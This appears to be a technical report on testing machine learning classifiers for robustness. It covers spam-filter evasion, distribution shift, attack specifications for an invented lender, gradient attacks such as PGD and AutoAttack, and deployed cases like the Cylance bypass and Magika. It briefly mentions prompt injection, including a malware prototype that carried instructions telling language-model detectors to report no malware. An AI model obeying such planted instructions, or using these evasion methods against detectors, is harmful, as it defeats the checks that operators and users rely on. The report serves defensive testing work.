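# Testing machine learning models for robustness before and after deployment

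## What robustness means and why a good test score does not show it

Robustness is how well a machine learning model maintains its required performance when its inputs change in a stated way. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call a model robust when variations within a specified range do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance. The tolerance depends on the model's use, and is much smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that sorts email. Nobody can check a claim that a model is robust unless both the range of changes and the tolerance are stated.

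A model's score on test data, the usual measure of its quality, covers only inputs that resemble the ones its builders collected. In use, the model may receive different inputs, such as a message that a spammer has reworded or an image of a traffic sign partly covered by snow.

### The classifier and its test score

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Its builders collect examples with known answers, called training data, and an algorithm derives the sorting rule from them by adjusting the classifier's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. For each new input, the classifier usually produces a score, and whoever runs the system picks a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts.

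*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) built a spam filter simple enough to follow by hand, then attacked it. The filter used naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them, word by word, by how much more common that word is in spam than in legitimate mail. The result is the message's score. The threshold for blocking depended on the value assigned to each outcome. With a correct decision worth 1, a missed spam −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. When the penalty for blocking legitimate mail rose to 1,000, the threshold rose to 500.5 to 1. The filter then missed 165 spam messages instead of 94, and blocked one legitimate message instead of two.

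Those counts come from a held-out test set, labelled examples that the builders keep out of training and use only for counting errors. Dalvi and colleagues worked with 2,893 messages sent to a linguistics mailing list and divided them into ten parts, so that each part could serve in turn as the test set. At the threshold of 5.5 to 1 they obtained these results:

| | Marked as spam | Let through | Total |
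|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail | 2 | 2,410 | 2,412 |
| Spam as sent | 387 | 94 | 481 |
| The same spam with up to 20 added words | 0 | 481 | 481 |

Spam is the positive class here, the class the system is meant to detect. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model marks as positive, which is 80.5% (387 of 481) on the spam as sent. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model marks as positive, here 0.08% (2 of 2,412). The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually positive, which is 16.6% in this collection. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, here 96.7%.

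The proportion of the filter's marks that are correct depends on the base rate. On the mailing list, 2 of the 389 messages it marked were legitimate. If the same filter, with the same two rates, were used on a mail stream in which only 1% of messages are spam, it would mark about 805 spam messages and 82 legitimate ones in every 100,000, so roughly one mark in eleven would be wrong.

The bottom row of the table shows the results of an attack in which a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message but change nothing else. All 481 messages got through. Adding a word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam divides the odds that a message is spam by about ten. A message that starts at a million to one in favour of spam therefore reaches even odds after six such words, well under the threshold for blocking. Overall accuracy fell only to 83.3%, just below the 83.4%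 that a filter would score if it blocked nothing.

This spammer knew all of the filter's parameters, which real spammers seldom do. *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, calls that assumption unrealistic and instead studies attackers who must first reverse-engineer the filter. The figure of 481 therefore shows what a fully informed attacker could do with 20 added words and doesn't predict how much spam would get through in an ordinary week. The altered messages also still contained evidence that they were spam, and a second filter, which Dalvi and colleagues designed to counter this attack, missed only 93 of them.

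### Two ways the test stops resembling use

A model's test score indicates how well it will perform in use if the cases it meets there come from the same source as the test cases, in the same proportions. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed. Ben Braiek and Khomh say this assumption fails in most applications because a finite training set cannot cover the endless variety of real cases. They treat good performance on data that fits the assumption as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

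A model can fail because of an adversarial input, which someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong or unwanted output. It can also fail without anyone targeting it, because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. New equipment or new habits can cause such a shift, for example. Spam filters face both problems. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes a stream of spam that changes as products and scams become popular, and senders who distort their words to get past whatever filter is in place.

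A model can cope with a shift in its data and still fail on altered inputs. Dalvi and colleagues also took the kind of filter that had missed every altered message, trained it on the linguistics list, and ran it on a different collection, in which the legitimate mail consisted of conference and job messages. Its results were "only marginally worse" than those of a filter trained on the second collection. This is weak evidence about shift in general, because it concerns one pair of collections, the team gave no figures, and they left the base rates out of the calculation because the proportion of spam differed so much between the collections (16.6% against 55%).

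Methods for keeping up with shift do not protect against attackers either. Dalvi and colleagues observed that these methods allow the data to change over time but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. An attacker's changes do depend on it. In one simulation of repeated rounds, a spam filter learned from each round's altered mail, so the spammer's favourite words stopped being useful and he dropped them. The words then became useful again, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two values.

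The two tests measure different quantities. Count 1 when the model gets a case wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Then:

- error under shift = the average count over cases drawn from the new population;
- error under attack = the average, over cases from the original population, of the highest count that any allowed change to each case can produce.

A tester can estimate the shift figure by drawing a sample and counting. The attack figure depends on the worst allowed change to each input, which the tester has to search for. Random trials are a poor way to search. If one allowed change in ten thousand overturns a prediction, a hundred random changes have about a 1% chance of including it, while an attacker needs to find it only once. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance.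 Worst-case performance is a poor guide to ordinary losses, however, because most inputs do not come from an attacker.

### From spam filters to language models

Research on evasion predates modern neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues list a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li among the early examples, followed by work on spam in 2004. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, then added random noise to disrupt filters that had learned to read it.

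The image results that made the subject famous came from an attempt to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, not to attack them. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected large changes to the object or its background. The changes they found were almost invisible. Biggio's group reached a similar method the same year while trying to get malicious files past detectors. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the calculation to a single step per image.

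Many of these attacks have been demonstrated only in the laboratory, but others have been used against deployed systems. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues report this case and another in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial samples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing perturbations. Because the researchers examined only samples the detector already doubted, the count of 100 does not measure how many pages fooled it outright.

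Language models take instructions as input, so a user can word a request to get around the developer's restrictions, or an outsider can plant hostile text in a document that the model will later read. Attackers do not need to hide these changes from human view, and the harm may be a leaked file or a forbidden answer instead of a wrong label.

### Where attacks on inputs belong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues as its report AI 100-2, whose current edition is from March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples or tampers with the model itself. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker alters the model's inputs. Privacy attacks also target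 deployed models, and extract information about the training data or the model. NIST's category of privacy attacks includes model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's workings by sending it queries.

The taxonomy distinguishes three attacker goals for predictive models: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong outputs, and obtaining private information. For systems that generate text or images, it adds a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker wants the system to produce output that its restrictions forbid.

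From here on, this report covers attacks on inputs, meaning evasion and its counterparts for language models. Extraction and poisoning are also relevant, because an attacker who has extracted a model can use the copy to prepare altered inputs, and a backdoor, which is a form of poisoning, usually requires the attacker to teach the model a hidden pattern during training and later put that pattern into an input. A clean result from an evasion test does not rule out a backdoor, because the tester does not know the pattern. NIST has reported an error in the index of its numbered attack types, on page x of Vassilev and colleagues, which matters to anyone citing those types.

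The NIST taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as those caused by distribution shift. A validator who tests only for the attacks it lists therefore leaves a large part of robustness untested.

### What a validator has to answer

People often confuse validation, verification and monitoring. Validation means testing, mostly before release, whether a model is fit for its intended use. (A "validation set" is different. It is data that builders use to choose settings while developing the model.) Verification means checking whether a model meets a written specification. For robustness, this can mean proving mathematically that no allowed change to a given input alters the prediction, and such a proof is only as useful as the specification. Monitoring begins after release, when the operator tracks inputs, outputs and, where they become known, the true outcomes.

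A validator first has to state what change the model must withstand, and how large. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring accuracy at increasing strengths of attack, because a model that is more accurate on clean data can lose accuracy faster and end up less accurate than another. They illustrate this with two invented classifiers and also report a real case, in which a robot's vision system had to recognise 28 kinds of object. A version with a defence that rejected unfamiliar inputs made a few more mistakes on clean images but was better protected against small changes. The defence stopped working against larger changes, so a fair report of whether it works has to include the size of the change.

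How much loss is acceptable depends on which measure of performance the validator uses. One common summary divides accuracy on the changed data by accuracy on the clean data, so a result near 1 means a robust model. The attack on the spam filter cut its true positive rate from 80.5% to zero, so it no longer catches any spam, yet the ratio is 83.3 / 96.7, or 0.86, which looks respectable.

The validator also has to say which people the figures apply to. The filter's false positive rate describes people who write to a list for linguists. It could be several times higher for a small group of people who write in another style, and the overall average would change little. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that models learn common cases well and struggle where examples are sparse, so a group with few examples in the data is a likely place for hidden errors.

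The false positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms. A standard 95% interval around it runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%. At the upper end, the filter on the 1%-spam stream would block about 300 legitimate messages in every 100,000, not 82. More test data would narrow the interval but would not make up for testing with an attack that was too weak. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. The most aggressive evasion they could devise succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear form, but Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. Biggio's group then wrote an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which a model's score changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF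 detectors were also open to evasion.

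## Deciding what the model must withstand

A robustness specification sets out which changes a model must withstand and how much performance its operator is willing to lose. Validators should write it before they run any tests, because otherwise they could choose only changes that the model has already withstood.

The example here is an invented lender whose model scores each personal loan application on how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender approves applications that score above the decision threshold. It receives 10,000 applications a month, 95% from group A and 5% from group B. The groups could differ in ethnicity, age or any other attribute relevant to the lender or the law. Clean accuracy is 95% in both groups, so in a normal month the model gets 475 of group A's 9,500 applications wrong and 25 of group B's 500.

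### The attacker

If someone might attack the model, the specification needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that the threat model should cover the whole system and not just the machine learning model, because real attackers want more than a wrong prediction. For example, a fraudster who wants a lender's money needs the model to approve the loan, but may also have to get past an identity check or a clerk who phones the employer.

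The attacker's goal also determines which errors to count. Applicants who inflate their income want approval, so the tester counts the applications that should be refused but would cross the approval threshold with an allowed change. Changes that would push a good application below the threshold don't help this attacker.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model, from white-box attackers, who have its parameters, to black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. They also differ in how they reach it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers access through a public interface, through a product that uses the model, and through the physical place where data is collected. People reach the lender's model through an online form that returns only "approved" or "refused". If the form also displayed the score, an attacker could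 tell from each attempt whether a change had helped.

Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, or inputs, the attacker submits. This leaves out people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. Each attempt on the lender uses up an identity that can pass its checks, so the lender's specification should give the money and days an attack requires as well as the number of queries.

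### Why "imperceptible" is the wrong limit

The specification has to state which changes the attacker can make. Research on images usually does this with a perturbation budget, ε, and allows any altered input x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where x is the original input and p selects the way of measuring size. With p = ∞ the budget limits the largest change to any single number, with p = 2 it limits the straight-line distance, and with p = 0 it limits how many numbers change. For pictures, a small ε is a stand-in for a human judgement, namely that a person would still give the altered picture the same label. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes how most research came to call a network robust if it classifies a certain share of such altered test inputs correctly, and calls it unclear how this applies to real deployments or to other kinds of data.

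Limiting every input to the same small change works badly for a loan application. Suppose a tester rescales every field to run from 0 to 1 and lets each one move by 0.05. If missed payments run from 0 to 10, the tester may try an applicant with 1.5 missed payments instead of 2, which no real application can contain. The limit also rules out trying a different loan purpose, which an applicant can change with one click, because the model stores each purpose as a separate 0 or 1 and switching moves two of those numbers by 1.

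*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), a paper on attacking models of tabular data, collects the restrictions that earlier researchers proposed instead of a single budget. They include whether a field can change at all, what type of value it takes, its upper and lower bounds, its relations to other fields, and what a change costs and gains the attacker. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the literature, adds that automated systems or experts often catch alterations that ignore such restrictions. For the lender they sort changes like this:

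| Change to an application | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declared income rises from $30,000 to $32,500, and the ratio of debt to income falls accordingly | Yes | The lender asks for payslips only when declared income is more than 10% above its own estimate, here $30,000 |
| The same rise in income, with the ratio unchanged | No | The lender's software calculates the ratio, so no such application can arrive |
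| Loan purpose changes from "debt consolidation" to "home repairs" | Yes | Nobody checks it |
| Loan term changes from 36 to 48 months | Yes | The applicant chooses it |
| Missed payments fall from 2 to 0 | No | The figure comes from a credit bureau |
| Time in current job rises to 15 years for an applicant aged 22 | No | The two fields contradict each other |

Whether an attacker can change a protected attribute depends on who supplies it and who checks it. If loan applicants type in their own age and the lender never compares it with a document, age belongs on the list of fields an attacker can alter. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes treating gender, age and ethnic group as immutable in loan data, because changing them to influence an approval would be biased. That is a rule for testers, and a fraudster will not follow it.

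Small changes can still matter where a person reviews the application. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* cites work with a major bank in which staff could stop attacks through manual checks, so a successful attack also had to look plausible to them. The paper measured plausibility by straight-line distance because that was the most established choice, and noted that nobody had compared the alternatives with human assessments.

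Malware does not have to look unchanged to a person, so this reason for limiting the size of a change does not apply. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out that a file is malicious because of what it does, regardless of how its bytes look to a person. A file that still does harm after 1,000 bytes have changed is still a valid attack, and changing 100 bytes inside a hidden comment is no more noticeable than changing 10. They still count changed bytes to show how difficult an attack is and to compare defences, which is a sensible use of the number.

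Deleting "not" from a sentence changes only three letters but reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. A budget for text should therefore list the permitted edits or require that readers find the meaning unchanged. On physical objects, an attacker can use a large, visible sticker, so the useful limits are its size, its placement, and the distances and angles at which it has to work. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out more generally that real attackers don't have to limit themselves to changes that people cannot notice.

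### The written specification

The remaining parts of the specification apply whether or not anyone attacks the model. Operating conditions are the ordinary changes that the model must tolerate, such as a rise in unemployment or a new form on which people leave more fields blank. The specification should give a range for each condition, because otherwise the tester can't decide how large a change to test.

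The measure needs at least two figures if one alone can hide a failure. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on data from 451,000 real phishing sites. One of them, PhishZoo, detected 78.25% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93.2% of the legitimate pages.

Here is the lender's specification, with invented figures throughout:

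| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Approval of an application that deserves refusal |
| Knowledge | Published lending criteria and the results of earlier applications, but not the model's parameters |
| Access | Online form that returns only "approved" or "refused" |
| Queries | 3 applications a month for each identity, with up to 50 identities |
| Cost | Up to $500 and two weeks of work for each identity |
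| Fields that can change | Declared income (by up to 10%), loan purpose, amount and term |
| Fields that cannot change | Date of birth, existing debts and missed payments. Calculated fields follow from the others |
| Operating conditions | Unemployment up to 3 percentage points higher, and up to 5% of optional fields blank |
| Groups | A and B, with separate results for each |
| Measure | Accuracy on unaltered, attacked and shifted applications, plus true and false positive rates |
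| Tolerated loss | At most 5 percentage points of accuracy in either group |

The tolerated loss is provisional until the lender decides on release. It would permit 475 more wrong decisions a month in group A and 25 more in group B. A limit on overall accuracy alone would protect group B very poorly. If the lender allowed a drop of 2 points overall, accuracy in group B could fall from 95% to 55% while group A's stayed the same. The model would then make 9,025 correct decisions in group A and 275 in group B, which is still 93% of the 10,000 monthly decisions.

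### Whether protection against attack is worth its cost

Many deployed models are never attacked, although all of them encounter changing data. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies would do better with ordinary security and process controls than with models that resist attack. The revised version that Raff and colleagues published at a conference on AI and ethics in 2025 keeps the cost model and adds the caveat that its ratings of attacks describe an average company, not any particular one.

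Raff and colleagues begin their case with the drawbacks of robust models, which are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and, by their estimate, take 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount of computing to train. For a large network, that could cost millions of dollars. The expense is a weaker objection for a lender, whose model may have a few dozen fields and train in minutes on an ordinary computer.

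They then argue that attacks are too rare to justify the loss of accuracy. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error on an attack costs cₐ. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. The expected cost of one prediction is then:

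- ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
- robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error cost the same, the models break even when z = Ap. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. (Both versions print an intermediate equation with a factor of z missing, but the result is right.)

Training costs make a robust model harder to justify. Suppose the lender could have a robust model with 94.5% accuracy for an extra $500,000 a year. If 1% of applications were attacks, the ordinary model would make 595 errors a month and the robust one 550. The robust model would prevent 540 errors a year, so it would pay for itself only if each error cost the lender more than about $926.

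The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues reject for loans. A borrower approved by mistake may repay voluntarily or under a court order, while a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that will not help recover it. If a successful attack costs r = cₐ/cₙ times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even loss becomes z = rpA / (1 − p + rp). With r = 10, the lender could accept a loss of 8.7 points, down to an accuracy of 86.3%. However, the calculation overstates the benefit of robust training, since real robust models still fail against some attacks.

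The value of p can also change over time. Fraudsters who find a method that works will use it again and tell others. Raff and colleagues concede something similar. They predict that attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security, so they want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans even where it is not urgent.

A further premise is that attackers rarely know enough about a model to attack it, and that those who do have easier options. For example, someone able to alter a hospital's scans undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge of the model, and 100% of the time with full knowledge. But companies often build on published models, which attackers can study at leisure. MITRE gives the technique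 of acquiring public models and datasets its highest maturity label, "Realized".

Finally, they claim that cheaper controls can deal with most of the remaining attacks. A company can demand a credit card or a verified account before it accepts inputs, add hand-written rules, and retrain the model often enough that an attack soon stops working. It can also audit randomly chosen decisions to estimate how common attacks are. If the lender fully investigated 300 random applications and found no fraud, it could be 95% confident that p was below 1%, provided its investigators can recognise fraud. These controls are worth having in any case, but some are themselves classifiers, and others depend on one.

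### Attacks on systems in use

Raff and colleagues checked their argument against eight published cases, drawn mainly from MITRE's catalogue. They concluded that robust methods help most when a break-in has exposed the model or its data, or when the company ships the model to customers, who can take it apart.

In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found that the neural network in Cylance, an antivirus product already in use, relied too heavily on particular strings of text. Appending those strings to a malicious file usually made the product classify the file as harmless. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85%, while Cylance's own tests put it at 50%. The attack didn't require rewriting the malware, so unsophisticated attackers could use it. Lowd and Meek had published the same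 method in 2005 for spam filters, adding legitimate words to spam to get it through. Cylance removed the features most open to tampering, strengthened the model, and described the flaw as fully fixed three days after learning of it. The CERT Coordination Center, however, expected the remaining features to leave enough room for similar attacks and recommended using other layers of detection alongside the model. Here even Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the only workable remedies.

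The best evidence against their general argument comes from Gmail. Its malware detection runs quick signature checks, then uses file-type classifiers, including a neural network named Magika, to send each attachment to a suitable scanner. An attacker who makes Magika misclassify a PDF can get it sent to a scanner that does not specialise in PDFs. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail was using, so Nasr and colleagues, working with Google's permission, had full knowledge of the model without breaking into anything. They adapted a gradient-based attack designed for language models and fooled Magika 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes of a file.

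That figure is for Magika alone. The researchers showed only that evading Gmail's full detection system was possible, and they assumed that new malware would get past the signature checks. They then built a hardened version of Magika, which Google put into service. A well-resourced attacker changing 50 bytes succeeded against it 20% of the time. The case undermines the idea that attackers must break in before they can carry out a white-box attack. It also shows that Google considered robustness worthwhile in one component, although no criminal is known to have used this attack.

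The attacks criminals actually carried out have tended to be cruder. MITRE records losses of more than $77 million from an attack on a face recognition system at a foreign tax authority. According to Raff and colleagues, the authority was in China, and the thieves combined stolen photographs with deepfakes to pass as other people, then issued fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues think registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have stopped most of the fraud. A classifier that resisted small pixel changes would not obviously have helped, since the attackers showed it convincing pictures of the wrong person.

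Phishers also prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study of uncertain phishing pages Vassilev and colleagues report, add that most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data and that the attackers' tricks were decades old. Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 pages that detectors had missed. Some had no logo or a recoloured one, and one copied Facebook's login page but put the name in capitals and a different font. Some of these changes may be due to carelessness rather than evasion, because a finished page does not reveal why its maker left out the logo. In experiments, Ji and colleagues also found that computed perturbations defeated several of the detectors.

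Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. One reason they mention is that large operators such as Facebook filter spam through several layers, which block repeated probing early and delay the final outcome, so attackers get little feedback from the model. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the finding for network intrusion detection systems, but it relied on the earlier search instead of running a new one. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Such attacks may be missing from the database because victims did not notice the use of gradients or kept quiet about it.

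Validators who use such catalogues should check what each entry means. MITRE marks cases as either an "Exercise", which researchers staged, or an "Incident". An attack labelled an incident may still have failed. For example, one incident is a 2025 malware prototype that contained instructions for language-model detectors to report no malware, and the researchers who discovered it found that it did not work on the models they tried. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a filter that sorts techniques by maturity, which helps validators decide what to test first.

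Banks and other financial institutions are also among the exceptions that Raff and colleagues make, because high rewards keep attracting attackers. The lender should therefore test its model against the attacks in its specification, but start with cheap controls. If it took every applicant's income from payroll records, for example, an attacker could change only purpose, amount and term. A more robust model is worth its drawbacks if changes to those fields still cause more wrong approvals than the specification allows.

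## Testing a classifier with deliberate attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under every change its specification allows. It equals 1 minus the error under attack. For inputs x with true labels y, a model f and a set S of allowed changes δ:

robust accuracy = average, over the test inputs, of the minimum over δ in S of 1[f(x + δ) = y]

The bracket equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a single allowed change that causes a wrong answer makes the input count as a failure. Leaving the input unchanged counts as an allowed change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

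Nobody can try every change to a photograph, or even to a loan application with thirty fields, so an attack searches S for a harmful one. Finding one shows that the model fails on that input, but the search can miss harmful changes that exist. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower it.

### A loan score worked by hand

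If the model is linear, the tester can find the worst change without searching. Suppose the lender's model used just three fields: declared income, loan amount and loan term. Each is standardised, so one unit equals one standard deviation. The model multiplies them by weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results, and approves any application that scores above 0. One good applicant scores 0.9, and the test lets each field change by up to 0.3.

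Lowering income by 0.3 takes 0.6 off the score, raising the amount by 0.3 takes off 0.3, and shortening the term by 0.3 takes off 0.15. The total is 0.3 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, so the score falls from 0.9 to −0.15 and the model refuses the applicant. No other allowed change lowers the score more, because every field has already moved as far as it can in the direction that lowers it. The smallest limit at which the approval can flip is 0.9 / 3.5, or about 0.257. Below that limit, no allowed change can flip the approval, and this guarantee is a simple case of a certificate.

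The fraudster in the lender's specification wants the opposite result, and the same arithmetic applies. If an application that should be refused scores −0.9, the fraudster can raise the score by 1.05 to 0.15 and win approval. If the lender takes income from payroll records, the fraudster can change only the amount and term. The score can then rise by at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, to −0.45, so the lender still refuses the application.

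If a tester instead picked each of the three movements at random between −0.3 and 0.3, about one try in 384 would overturn the good applicant's approval. A hundred tries would have a 23% chance of overturning it at least once.

### From one step to many

In a neural network, the tester cannot read the worst direction off the weights, but a computer can calculate it for the immediate surroundings of an input. The tester first chooses a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss then gives, for each field or pixel, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, keeps only the sign of each of these rates and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

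x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

This single step finds the exact worst case for the linear loan score, but it can miss the worst case on a curved model. Suppose that as one field rises, an applicant's score drops from 0.9 to −0.2 at a change of 0.15, then climbs back to 0.9 at a change of 0.3. A single step of 0.3 skips the drop, so the applicant is still approved. Three steps of 0.05 would have reached 0.15, where the score is −0.2.

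Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes the smaller steps:

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the allowed changes.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone further than ε from the original or outside its valid range. This is the projection.
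5. Check whether the model now gives a wrong answer, and if it does not, return to step 2.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write one update as

δₜ = proj_S(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L))

and treat Goodfellow's method as the version with a single step. The version with several steps comes from a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues.

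The step size and the number of steps together limit how far the search can travel. A search that starts at one edge of the allowed range needs steps that add up to 2ε to reach the other edge. Steps that are too large jump over dips, as the single step did, and taking more of them does not help if the search keeps alternating between the same two points.

Testers also restart PGD from several random points, because a single run can miss the deepest dip in the applicant's score. PGD follows the local gradient, which may lead away from a deeper dip on the other side of the starting point. Only a run that begins on that side will find it. Testers count the input as a failure if any run succeeds.

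### The order of a test

A test should begin with the fast gradient sign method and a short PGD run, because they take little compute. If these attacks reduce the model's performance below what its specification requires, the tester can stop and report the failure. If they don't, the tester has learned little and moves on to stronger attacks.

The usual next step for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks and needs almost no settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary training loss, whose gradient can shrink almost to nothing when a model is very confident. The other avoids that problem by using the relative gap between the model's top scores. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps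 those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer.

When a model is tested with such a set of attacks, an input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs the model gets right, one attack makes it misclassify inputs 1 to 20 and another makes it misclassify inputs 15 to 30. Robust accuracy is 80% under the first attack and 84% under the second, but only 70% under both together. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls this combined figure "ensemble accuracy" and reports it alongside the AutoAttack result.

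*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration on 50 photographs, of which a defended model labels 46 correctly. A basic PGD attack leaves 29 correct (58%). The first of AutoAttack's components leaves 27, and the second reduces that to 26 (52%). The same model scores 59.53% on the leaderboard, where the full AutoAttack runs on the whole test set. A weak attack always raises the estimate of accuracy under attack, while a sample of 50 can shift it in either direction, by as much as 14 points at 95% confidence.

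A tester cannot correct for a weak attack by subtracting a standard amount. Bartoldson and colleagues put the difference between a 40-step PGD attack and AutoAttack at about 1 point on their models. On eleven classifiers of larger photographs in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), AutoAttack lowered accuracy 2.3 to 6 points further than a 100-step PGD attack did. The difference can change which model looks better. One of the eleven led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The gap under AutoAttack is only seven of the 1,000 test images, so it is safer to conclude that the lead disappeared than that it reversed.

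The third stage uses attacks that rely only on the model's outputs. Some, such as Square Attack, need the model's scores. Others need only the final decision, which is all that the lender's online form reveals. The tester should run these attacks in two separate tests. The first estimates what the attacker in the lender's specification could achieve, so it keeps to that attacker's limit of 150 queries a month. The second uses many thousands of queries to check whether the gradient attacks missed something.

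Last comes an adaptive attack, which the tester designs against the particular defence. Imagine that the lender adds a second model that sends unusual applications to a clerk. A standard attack on the loan model would produce strange applications, the second model would catch most of them, and the defence would appear to work. An adaptive attacker searches for applications that raise the loan score and keep the unusualness score low at the same time, for example by maximising

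loan score − λ × unusualness score

and trying several values of λ. No software package can do this stage unaided, because someone has to understand the defence and work out which part of it stops the ordinary attacks.

### Robustness that is not there

A test can easily overstate a model's robustness if something accidentally breaks the attack. Suppose the lender rounds every score to the nearest whole number before comparing it with 0. The good applicant's 0.9 becomes 1 and the model approves. A tiny change to any field leaves the rounded score at 1, so the gradient is zero, and neither the fast gradient sign method nor PGD started from the original application changes anything. The test wrongly suggests that nothing can overturn the approval. The worst change from the hand calculation still lowers the underlying score to −0.15, which rounds to 0, and the model refuses. An attacker who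 ignores the rounding and follows the gradient of the underlying score finds this change immediately.

Researchers call gradients that mislead an attack in this way masked or obfuscated. Rounding can cause this, and so can randomness. If a defence resizes each image by a random amount, the gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker has to average over many runs. Decision trees, which many lenders use, have the same flat steps as the rounded score, so testers can't learn anything about their robustness from a gradient attack.

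Taking too few steps can also make a model look more robust than it is, even if the model is smooth. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) attacked census records while training an income classifier. They allowed each standardised field to move by 0.3 but took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so no field could move by more than 0.10. They acknowledge this, and their final tests use steps of a fifth of the budget. With the training settings, the loan applicant's score would fall by only 0.10 × 3.5 = 0.35, to 0.55, and the approval would pass a test it should fail.

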